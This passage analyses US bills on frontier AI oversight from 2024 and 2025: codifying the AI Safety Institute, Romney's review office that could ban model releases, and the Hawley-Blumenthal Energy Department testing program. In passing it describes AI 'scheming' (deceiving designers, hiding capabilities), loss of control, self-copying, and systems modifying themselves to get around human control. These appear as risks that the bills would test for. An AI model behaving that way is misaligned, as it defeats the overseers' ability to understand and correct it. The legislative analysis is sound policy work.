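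Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, added a limit on cooperation with China. China could not join the proposed coalition on standards until the U.S. Trade Representative found that it had met its World Trade Organization commitments. Officials would then have to justify China's participation to Congress. The Future of Life Institute thought the restriction could hinder technical cooperation on safety, and proposed letting the head of the AI Safety Institute decide when talks with China would be safe and useful.

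Young's amendment would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement), which could raise private donations and transfer funds to NIST. NIST could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. The foundation would have to disclose its donors and adopt conflict-of-interest rules. Even so, the Future of Life Institute worried that corporate donors might influence the research, or that Congress might treat donations as a reason to appropriate less money.

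### H.R. 9497: a House bill with a different name

On September 9, 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The two led the House's bipartisan AI task force. Their cosponsors included Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee. Obernolte also sponsored the 2026 bill that would write CAISI into law.

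The House's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. The bill used the word "safety" in the center's duties but not in its name. It would have allowed the center to evaluate and benchmark AI systems, research measurement, and advise other agencies on managing AI risks. It would also have required NIST to support research on risks over several time spans and to assess how AI could threaten economic or national security. The Senate committee's text assigned the institute no comparable duty. However, the House bill did not provide for testbeds, prizes, or datasets, and it did not mention AI-generated content.

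The House sponsors were more explicit than the senators about keeping the office out of regulation. Their bill gave no regulatory authority to any federal, state, tribal, or local agency and did not require companies to share data. If a company shared information with NIST for the center's work, no agency at any level of government could use it to regulate that company.

The Future of Life Institute called this last provision "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed an urgent danger. The argument for it is that a voluntary office depends on companies' trust, and a developer might withhold a model if the test results could later support a case against the company. The Senate committee addressed the same concern by limiting who could see confidential information. Under the House bill, the center could have warned another agency about a dangerous model, but that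 agency could not have used the company's information to regulate it.

| | S. 4178 as introduced | S. 4178 as approved in committee | H.R. 9497 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to establish it | One year | 90 days | None; depends on appropriations |
| Head of the office | A director appointed by the under secretary | Not specified | The under secretary or a designee |
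| Evaluations | Regular capability evaluations with partners | Assessment of AI systems and support for red-teaming | Evaluation and benchmarking permitted |
| Testbeds | Yes | Yes, for seven years | No |
| Use of company information | Voluntary | Voluntary, with access limited to the company and the institute | Voluntary, and no agency may use it to regulate the company |
| Money authorized for the office | None specified | None specified | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
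| Technical experts NIST may hire outside the normal process | 30, through 2035 | 30, through 2035 | 15, through 2029 |
| Expiry of the office | None | None | After six years |

The figures of 15 and 30 came from a cap on special appointments at NIST, which both bills would have amended, and the office could also have had ordinary employees. The Future of Life Institute misread the figures as limits on each office's whole staff and found even 30 extremely restrictive.

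The House Science Committee approved the bill on September 11, two days after its introduction. The committee amended it and passed it by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) reported that it was the only one of the nine bills in the markup to draw dissent. Lofgren, though a cosponsor, said the bill significantly underfunded the work it gave NIST. She also disliked the institute's new name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad because the institute was already operating and its mission would not change.

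Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the $10 million figure, arguing that Canada and the United Kingdom were spending far more on their institutes. She withdrew it after discussion. Lucas answered that the amount matched the institute's current funding and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". The bill still included the figure when the Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost in December (CBO, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024). The House bill specified $10 million for one year, while the Senate bill left the amount to the appropriators.

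### Who wanted the institute in law, and who objected

Companies that the licensing proposals would have regulated supported authorizing the institute, as did groups that wanted stricter rules. Two days before the Senate markup, more than 45 organizations, including OpenAI, Meta, and Microsoft, sent the committees a letter urging them to authorize it. In the letter, summarized in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, they argued that safety tools and guidelines would encourage businesses to adopt AI. They also warned that without such an institute the United States could lose its lead to countries already developing their own tests and standards. The SIIA, a software industry association, endorsed the bill again after the vote.

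In September, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, and Scale AI endorsed the House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). On October 21, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to combine the two bills and pass the result before the end of the year.

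More than 60 organizations signed the letter from ITI and ARI (2024), according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation, and several groups concerned with AI's dangers, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. They wanted an institute with enough money to focus on research and on testing models before deployment. They also argued that a statute would give "much needed certainty" about NIST's role and help the United States influence international standards.

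The companies asked for an office that could not order them to do anything, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would have accepted a regulator. Safety groups had a different reason to settle for a voluntary office. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which put the institute's future in doubt.

Some Republicans also saw practical reasons to keep the institute. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who became a cosponsor after the election, said the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, but every agency could draw on experts at NIST. Another Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had signed on before the markup. The Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, eventually became a cosponsor too.

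Cruz led the opposition. At the markup he called the office "a radical AI Safety Institute" and said White House political officials and large technology companies would run it. He objected to Biden's directive that NIST guide other agencies and private industry toward standards for regulating AI, and to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental effects, and amplified social biases among the risks. In his opening remarks he accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies of hyping their inventions.

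The bill placed the institute inside NIST, so its text gives little support to the charge that the White House would run the institute. Cruz's objection about standards was stronger. NIST could not enforce its voluntary standards, but another agency could turn them into binding rules, and S. 4178 did not forbid this. The House bill's limits on regulation partly addressed this objection, but they covered the information companies supplied, not the standards NIST wrote.

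Young, by contrast, said in December that nobody had offered him a substantive objection to the policy. He was willing to rename the bill or edit it to meet concerns.

### The attempt to pass a bill after the election

Republicans won the presidency and the Senate on November 5, 2024, and kept the House. Congress still had to finish the annual defense authorization act, and the institute's supporters hoped to attach a version of their legislation to it.

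A week after the election, Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left and described the defense act as the only thing driving AI legislation. Republicans had little incentive to compromise, because they would soon control both chambers. But House and Senate negotiators were still discussing which AI measures to include in the defense act, and the bills the House Science Committee had approved in September were among the top contenders.

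The House sponsors remained hopeful that at least part of the bill would advance, in the defense act or some other way. Obernolte was "highly confident" and Lieu saw a reasonable chance, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, said Republicans avoided anything that might spend money or look like regulation, and he doubted that a bill without more money would achieve much. The institute was then operating on $10 million that Congress had provided in March, the same amount the House bill would authorize.

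Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had been working on a package of AI measures to add to must-pass legislation. Axios (2024) reported that they did not reach a deal. The final defense text, which negotiators released on December 7, contained few AI provisions. One of them established an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency, so Congress was willing to put an AI office into law when its work was part of national defense. The defense act became law before the end of the year, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025).

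Schumer gave his explanation in a Senate floor speech on December 10, printed in the Congressional Record (2024). He said that he and Johnson had agreed to have the committees keep working toward legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the election. He thanked Young and Rounds for their work and said a handful of Republicans should not be allowed to stop the effort. He added that Johnson was still talking to him about AI.

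Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, but Axios reported much the same thing two days later. Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw bills such as S. 4178 as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. His objection carried particular weight because he was the senior Republican on the committee responsible for the bill and would chair it from January. He had been unable to win a single vote for his moratorium in July, but by December he could wait because his party was about to take control of the Senate.

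The House never voted on its bill, even though Republicans controlled the chamber and Lucas and Obernolte both wanted it, so Cruz's opposition does not fully explain why the bill failed. The American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, lists the September committee vote as the last action. DLA Piper had predicted that the bills might run out of time because of the election-year calendar, even though they were not controversial in the House. A House vote would also have accomplished little unless the Senate acted.

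The Senate Commerce Committee formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate on December 18, more than four months after approving it and eleven days after the defense text came out. That left about two weeks to pass the bill, which had at least one determined opponent. Both bills lapsed on January 3, 2025. Young had already promised to reintroduce his, and a bill with the same title followed in 2026.

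## The AI Safety Review Office bill of December 2024

Senator Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024, the day after the Senate Commerce Committee formally reported S. 4178. The bill would have let a Commerce Department official forbid the release of an AI model. It put into legislative text the April 2024 framework on extreme risks, which Romney had signed with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. Those three senators cosponsored the bill, as did Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat.

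The bill saw no action after its introduction on December 19, 2024. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an unofficial record, lists only the introduction and a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* shows nothing later. Romney retired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. He had already given his last major speech, printed in KUER's *Mitt Romney’s farewell address from the Senate floor* (2024). In the announcement from Senator Hassan's office, he called the bill "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration.

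### Models, data centers and suppliers

The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) proposed that the new office oversee models that met three conditions. Training had to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in the April framework. The model had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be available to users in the United States.

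The third condition would have covered foreign developers that offered their models to Americans. But a model awaiting release has no users outside the company, so read literally, the condition could exempt the models the office was meant to review. Elsewhere, the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, which implies that it covers unreleased models. A court would therefore probably have read the condition as covering models meant for American users, but the sponsors would still have needed to fix the wording.

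The bill also counted anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose, as a developer. A small company that fine-tuned another company's model could therefore have had the same duties as the original developer. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's opening declaration that new requirements should not keep out new entrants.

At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, based on the weapons or cyber risks that models' capabilities posed. The bill gave the secretary no express power to make the changes, so changing the definition would have required another law.

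The bill would have required owners of the largest data centers to report their names and each facility's location. They would not have had to report who was using the machines or for what. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full capacity, a data center of that size would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of the theoretical capacity.

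The bill would have required companies that sell advanced chips and computers, or rent out computing power over the internet, to check their foreign customers. It identified the chips and computers by their export-control categories. At a minimum, the companies would have had to collect each customer's name and internet address, the place where the customer would use the product, and information on who ultimately owned the customer. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

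The bill set no minimum purchase for these checks, so they could have applied to a firm renting one small server to a customer abroad. But a foreign firm might have escaped them by buying through an American subsidiary, because the bill counted any company organized under American law as a United States person.

### The office and the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The office's head would have been an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, equal in rank to the head of NIST. The president would have appointed the under secretary with the Senate's consent, and the appointee would have needed national security experience.

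The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) gives the office's head the rank of assistant secretary, which is lower than the bill's rank of under secretary, and describes a team of 50 technical experts. The bill would have let the under secretary hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 employees outside the civil service rules, and the office could have had other staff.

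Eight agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and NIST, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill required the staff to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. It did not list chemistry, although chemical weapons were among the dangers the office would oversee. The under secretary could have added other fields. The bill authorized $50 million for the office without specifying a year. That was five times the AI Safety Institute's funding at the time.

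The bill would have kept the institute in a purely advisory role. NIST, acting through the institute, could have offered the office and developers technical assistance and advice on reducing the risks. NIST would have had a say in the standards and in the test that developers had to run, but the office would have designed the test, judged the results, and decided whether to forbid a release. This division would have let the institute keep working with companies on a voluntary basis while another official held the coercive powers.

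The bill might not have preserved the companies' trust. It required the office to write procedures to protect proprietary information that companies reported to it, but did not restrict what the institute could share with the office. A developer that asked the institute for help with a weak safeguard might have worried that the under secretary would find out. H.R. 9497, the House bill to codify the institute, would have prevented this by banning the use of such information for regulation. If Congress had passed both bills, the review office would have had to obtain the same information again under its own powers.

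S. 5616 also assumed that the institute would exist, but did not establish it in law or authorize money for it. The bill allowed NIST to help but did not require it to. If a later administration had closed the institute, the office would have lost a source of advice but kept all its powers.

### Duties during training

Within a year of the bill becoming law, the under secretary would have issued standards for red-teaming and similar techniques, in coordination with NIST, the Energy Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Developers would have had to meet the standards while developing and training a model, including when they selected and processed the data. The standards could have addressed only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

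The bill's red-teaming provisions were stricter than FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* and the senators' announcement suggest. The article describes them as an offer of assistance, and the announcement uses similar language. One clause of the bill refers to the standards as guidance, but a later one says developers "shall implement" them and report to the office on how they have done so.

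CISA would have led the work on separate cybersecurity standards to protect model weights and other sensitive information. These standards would also have been compulsory, and the office's reporting procedures could have included ways to verify compliance. The bill gave CISA no deadline, so developers might have had to follow the red-teaming rules for some time before any cybersecurity standards existed. The senators also dropped the April framework's requirement that developers notify the government before they begin training.

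### The test and the grounds for a ban

The under secretary would have had a year to design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. The senators called this a "take-home test" in their announcement. The evaluation would have had to measure whether a model increased the five risks above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

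The baseline would have included the help people could already get from textbooks, search engines and AI models below the computing threshold. As those smaller models improved, the baseline would have risen, making it easier for a new frontier model to pass. But a developer could not have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor's frontier model offered the same help, because the baseline excluded every covered model.

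The developer would have sent the results to the office with a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. "Deploy" meant selling, releasing or otherwise giving access to the model outside the developer's custody, and expressly included open-source release. A company could have used a model internally without notifying anyone.

The under secretary could then have chosen whether to review the model. In a review, officials would have assessed the test results against standard criteria and decided whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs and had followed the bill's other rules. They could have demanded any further materials they considered necessary.

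The under secretary could forbid deployment only after finding that the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A failure to report on cybersecurity, for instance, could have brought a fine but would not by itself have justified a ban. The under secretary had to explain any ban and could offer technical feedback to help the developer fix the problem. The April framework would have let officials license a riskier model for vetted customers only. The bill did not expressly let the under secretary set such conditions, so officials might have had to choose between a ban and an unrestricted release.

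The senators' announcement promises a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but its procedure comes close, since developers would not have needed a license and a model would have remained lawful unless the under secretary made an adverse finding. The announcement also compares the review to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a comparison that MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* mistakenly attributes to the bill. The comparison fits the bill's requirement to consult other agencies, but a single under secretary would have made the decision.

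### From notice to decision

Reviews could not have begun soon after enactment. The bill set a deadline of one year after enactment for the evaluation, the red-teaming standards and the regulations. If the Commerce Department had taken the full 180 days to open the office, the staff would have had about six months to finish all three.

Suppose the office is running and a developer has finished a model. The developer runs the evaluation in February and submits the results with its notice, which the under secretary accepts on March 1. The table shows the latest date for each later step if the office finds the model too dangerous, officials use all the time available, and the developer responds on the day it receives each decision.

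| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The office completes its review | May 29 |
| The developer receives the decision and asks for a second review | June 3 |
| The office completes the second review | August 31 |
| The developer receives the second decision and appeals to the Secretary of Commerce | September 5 |
| The secretary confirms or changes the decision | December 4 |

A developer whose model passed would have waited about three months for an answer, and one that lost at every stage would have waited about nine. The losing developer could have saved time by appealing directly to the secretary in June and received a decision by early September. The secretary is the under secretary's superior, so the appeal would have stayed inside the department. The bill did not provide for judicial review, although federal law generally lets a company challenge a final agency decision in court.

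The 90-day limit did not guarantee a prompt decision. The period began when the under secretary accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting one, so an overworked office could have met the limit while notices waited for acceptance. The bill also did not automatically clear a model if the office finished late.

A more serious problem was that the bill did not expressly forbid developers to deploy a model during a review, although it forbade anyone to deploy one that the under secretary had already prohibited. The developer in the example could have argued that it had met its obligations by March 1 and released the model on March 2. If a ban followed in June, the developer would presumably have had to cut off access to a model on its own computers, but it could not have recalled downloaded weights. The Secretary of Commerce could probably have closed this gap by regulation,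 since the bill let the secretary set timelines for developers' duties. But because the bill was meant to catch dangers before release, it should itself have required developers to wait for the review to finish.

The office would also have had little power over a model it had cleared. Under the bill, it could ban a model only after a review, and a review began when someone gave notice that they wanted to deploy a model. The bill did not provide for reopening a case if researchers discovered a dangerous ability after release.

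### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The under secretary would have imposed civil fines of up to $1 million a day on AI developers, data center owners, chip sellers and cloud companies that failed to comply with any part of the bill or its regulations, whether or not the violation was deliberate. The bill set no minimum fine, so the under secretary could have imposed a token fine for a late form. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the bill's requirements.

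The prison term applied only to models that the under secretary had banned. A developer that released a model without testing it or notifying the office would have faced fines and perhaps a court order, but not prison under this bill. A developer that followed the procedure, had its model banned, and released it anyway could have faced fines and prison. This difference gave a rich company some reason to skip the notice if it expected its model to fail, although 90 days of maximum fines would have cost $90 million.

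### The case for the bill and the objections

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", citing the heavy penalties and customer checks for security, and the review deadline and presumption of approval for innovation. Green-Lowe conceded that the bill came too late to pass in that Congress, and called it a blueprint for 2025. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise saw it as a bipartisan "launchpad" for the next Congress, as quoted by MacKenzie in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Carson warned that Congress could not leave AI risk to the last minute as it does government funding bills.

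The claim about cost is convincing for the great majority of AI companies, which would never have trained or modified a model above the threshold. It is less convincing for the few companies at the frontier, since a developer could lose its lead over a competitor during a three-month wait. The security benefit depended heavily on the quality of a test that nobody had yet designed.

It also depended on the developers who would run that test. They would have had a strong commercial interest in a good result, and the bill did not require anyone independent to repeat the work. The sponsors could answer that the government would write the test and the marking criteria, and that officials could demand more evidence when a result looked doubtful. Self-testing would also have kept the office small enough to staff. These answers are reasonable for a developer that reports honestly but misses something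 obvious. They are weaker for one that makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, because a half-hearted test of a dangerous model can produce the same results as a test of a safe one.

Safeguards that look adequate in a test may also fail in use. Daniel Christman, a co-founder of the AI security company Cranium, said in April 2024 in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that people could easily bypass the safeguards on widely available language models. He was discussing the framework, but the bill relied on safeguards just as much, because its test was whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks. The bill left the office to decide what met that test, so a demanding under secretary could have required proof that the safeguards would survive determined attack. For an open-weight model, that standard might have amounted to a ban,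 since users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

MIRI had objected that the April framework dealt only with misuse. MIRI (2024) saw a significant chance that highly capable systems would threaten human existence unless developers took extreme care. The senators did not widen the scope. MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the bill never mentioned misalignment and would have barred the under secretary from requiring tests for anything beyond the five named risks. A test of cyber abilities might have shown that a model could break out of its developer's control, but not whether it was likely to do so. The only other way the office could have addressed misalignment was through a study of unforeseen risks, which it would have sent to Congress within three years and at least every two years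 after that. The narrow scope probably made the bill easier for Republicans such as Romney and Moran to support, and it set a clear limit on what the office could demand of developers.

In comments published by LawAI (2025) on a draft California report, lawyers who study AI regulation called computing thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended capability tests as a complement. S. 5616 used both, but its tests could only clear models above the threshold and could not extend the bill to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. In President Trump's voluntary review of 2026, by contrast, classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

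Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, thought the April framework put oversight in the wrong place. Reese told PYMNTS that the Commerce Department and NIST were not oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. Reese also warned that a new agency would add a layer of approval for the military and intelligence services, and preferred to give oversight to the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The bill would have created the necessary powers in statute and given them to a new office within Commerce, separate from NIST. Reese's second objection still applied, because supplying a model to the Defense Department would have given access to someone outside the developer's custody, and the bill made no exception for military or intelligence customers.

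Opponents of AI licensing had a broader complaint. After Altman's testimony in 2023, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity warned in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* of compliance costs, weaker competition, and a smaller American lead over China. S. 5616 partly addressed these concerns with its high threshold, time limit, and default in favor of release. Moran said the sponsors had drafted it after hearing from the technology industry.

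Even with those concessions and a narrow list of risks, a compulsory review backed by prison terms would have been hard to pass through the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill. Ted Cruz was about to become its chair, as Transformer had reported in November. In a 2025 document, the committee presented the country's choice as one between "entrepreneurial freedom" and "the command-and-control policies of Europe", and described the 2024 election as a rejection of the Biden administration's AI rules.

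## The 2025 bill for mandatory testing by the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had outlined a licensing regime in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, nine months after S. 5616. Like that bill, it called for compulsory oversight of frontier models and went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require developers to submit their models for testing by the Department of Energy and provide whatever the department needed for the tests. Unlike S. 5616, it would not expressly let officials forbid the release of a model that did badly. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presented the bill as evidence that both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks, while the White House warned that regulation could slow innovation and help China.

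### Which systems and which risks

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. S. 5616 used the same threshold but added conditions about a model's purpose and its American users. Hawley and Blumenthal dropped those conditions, which avoids the question of whether the definition covers a model that nobody outside the company that built it can use yet.

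The 2025 bill could have used a definition based on capability. An earlier bill on the department's AI work, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, defined a foundation model partly by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. That definition could cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, though it would be harder to apply in advance.

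The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but the rule would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing another law.

The duties would apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that retrains someone else's frontier model might count as a developer, but the bill does not define how much modification is substantial.

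The department would test for "adverse AI incidents", a broader category than the weapons and cyber risks in S. 5616. The category includes weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. MIRI had found loss of control missing from the April 2024 framework.

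Some of the definitions in S. 2938 are loosely drafted. The bill describes loss of control in seven alternative ways, one of which is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions. That would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 100. Another kind of incident is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A strict reader could take the "and" to mean that all three must erode together. These faults would matter more if the bill punished incidents, but the definitions mostly determine what the department collects data on.

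The senators also defined artificial superintelligence, by three characteristics that must all be present:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The definition would also cover AI that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics. It would exclude a system far more capable than any person if that system had no prospect of altering itself. The bill would treat a developer the same whether or not its system met the definition. The department, however, would have to help Congress judge whether such a system is likely to arise and develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

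### What developers would have to do

Every covered developer would have to take part in the department's program and provide, on request, the materials needed to carry it out. These may include the AI system's code, training data and weights, the "interface engine" through which it runs, and detailed information about its training and architecture.

These duties would begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. They would also cover a model that the company uses only internally, if the company built it for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A separate clause would forbid a developer from deploying a covered system unless the developer is meeting both duties. As in S. 5616, deployment includes open-source release.

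A developer that broke either rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. S. 5616 set the same figure as a maximum. A year-long violation would cost a company at least $365 million, and the bill sets no upper limit. The bill includes no prison term and does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it. Unlike S. 5616, it does not expressly let the government ask a court to stop a release. A very rich company might decide to pay the fine, at least for a while.

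### The testing program

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to open the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would "offer standardized and classified testing" to estimate how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident. Its methods would have to match or exceed the "jailbreaking" techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that people are expected to use in practice. The red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers.

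Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, a term the bill does not define. This design is stronger than the "take-home test" in S. 5616 because the department, rather than the developer, would look for the danger.

The developer would receive a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures. The department would then use the data to recommend containment protocols and contingency plans.

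The public might learn very little from the testing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal promised that a federal body would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls. But the bill provides for reports only to developers and Congress, and much of the testing would be classified. The department could publish more if it chose to.

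### Whether a dangerous model could be kept off the market

The bill makes deployment depend on the developer's cooperation with the department, and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Suppose one developer hands over everything and learns from the report that its model readily helps attackers disable power stations. Another has a harmless model but refuses to hand over the training data. Read literally, the bill lets the first developer release its model the next day and fines the second at least $1 million a day if it releases its own.

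Journalists and analysts have interpreted the bill differently. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on releasing a model until it meets the bill's safety criteria. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) finds that the bill grants no regulatory oversight power, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must supply information or pay a penalty.

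The bill's text supports the second reading. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight. The department would also have to recommend "licensing requirements" to Congress later, which would make little sense if the bill had already created a license. This reading also fits Hawley's statement in the announcement that the bill would guarantee testing and oversight so that Congress and the public could be "better informed about potential risks".

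The best argument for the stricter reading rests on the word "participate", which the bill does not define. The department might argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, or until it has adopted the recommended safeguards. Finishing the tests is a plausible requirement, since a developer that withdrew partway through would hardly have participated. Requiring developers to adopt the safeguards is harder to justify, because the bill calls them recommendations.

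Officials could also delay a release by asking for more material, since a developer with an unanswered request might be out of compliance. S. 5616 gave its office 90 days to complete a review, but S. 2938 sets no deadline for a test. If participation means waiting for the results, a slow or hostile department could hold back a safe model indefinitely. If it means only enrolling and answering requests, a developer could release a model before anyone had tested it. The sponsors could fix both problems by defining participation and setting a time limit, but they would have to decide openly whether they wanted the department to have the power to refuse a release.

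| | S. 5616 (December 2024) | S. 2938 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | Energy |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Weaponization by adversaries, loss of control, deception, and harm to infrastructure, civil liberties and markets |
| Who runs the main test | The developer | The department |
| Power to forbid release after a bad result | Yes | None stated |
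| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Prison | Up to ten years for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | None |
| Money authorized | $50 million | None |

S. 2938 would require disclosure and testing, but it would not create premarket review unless the department stretched the meaning of one word in the bill.

### The plan for permanent oversight and the sunset

The bill would leave the larger decisions about overseeing advanced AI to a later Congress. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for that oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. If the program took the full 90 days allowed to open, the department would have 270 days to test models, analyze the results and write the first recommendation.

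That plan would summarize the test results, including signs that systems could copy themselves, deceive people or automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for regulation. It would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether the country needs a new office, a new agency or more money. Finally, it would cover rules that can keep up as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, since the sponsors evidently expected the bill's own threshold to become outdated.

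Congress would not have to act on any part of the department's plan. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and by then the department might have sent six or seven versions.

The bill sets an expiry date for the program but not for the duty to participate or the prohibition on deployment. Both would apply from the day of enactment, although the program would not have to exist until 90 days later. The bill does not say what happens before the program opens or after it closes, but a court would probably treat both requirements as suspended during those periods because nobody could participate.

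### Why Energy and not Commerce

The sponsors' announcement gives no reason for choosing the Department of Energy, so the reasons have to be inferred from the bill's design and the department's existing resources. The U.S. Senate's 2024 *Department of Energy AI Act* lists the main ones. The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, with decades of experience in advanced computing and machine learning. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, has classified and unclassified computing for that purpose.

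The bill calls for classified tests. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Daniel Colson of the advocacy group AI Policy Network pointed to an urgent need to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems for "strategic risks".

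Placing a compulsory scheme in Commerce also had a drawback, since S. 2938's powers would have changed the nature of CAISI, which depends on companies' consent. The sponsors avoided this by creating a new testing program in the Department of Energy. However, the bill does not mention CAISI or NIST, so it gives the two departments no instructions on how to divide the work.

The laboratories are much less suited to other parts of the bill. A red team can test whether a model will write code to attack a water plant, but it cannot measure in a laboratory whether the model will erode civil liberties or damage the labor market, because those effects depend on how millions of people and firms use the model and on what other laws allow. Economists and civil rights lawyers could help forecast these effects, but S. 2938 does not call for either.

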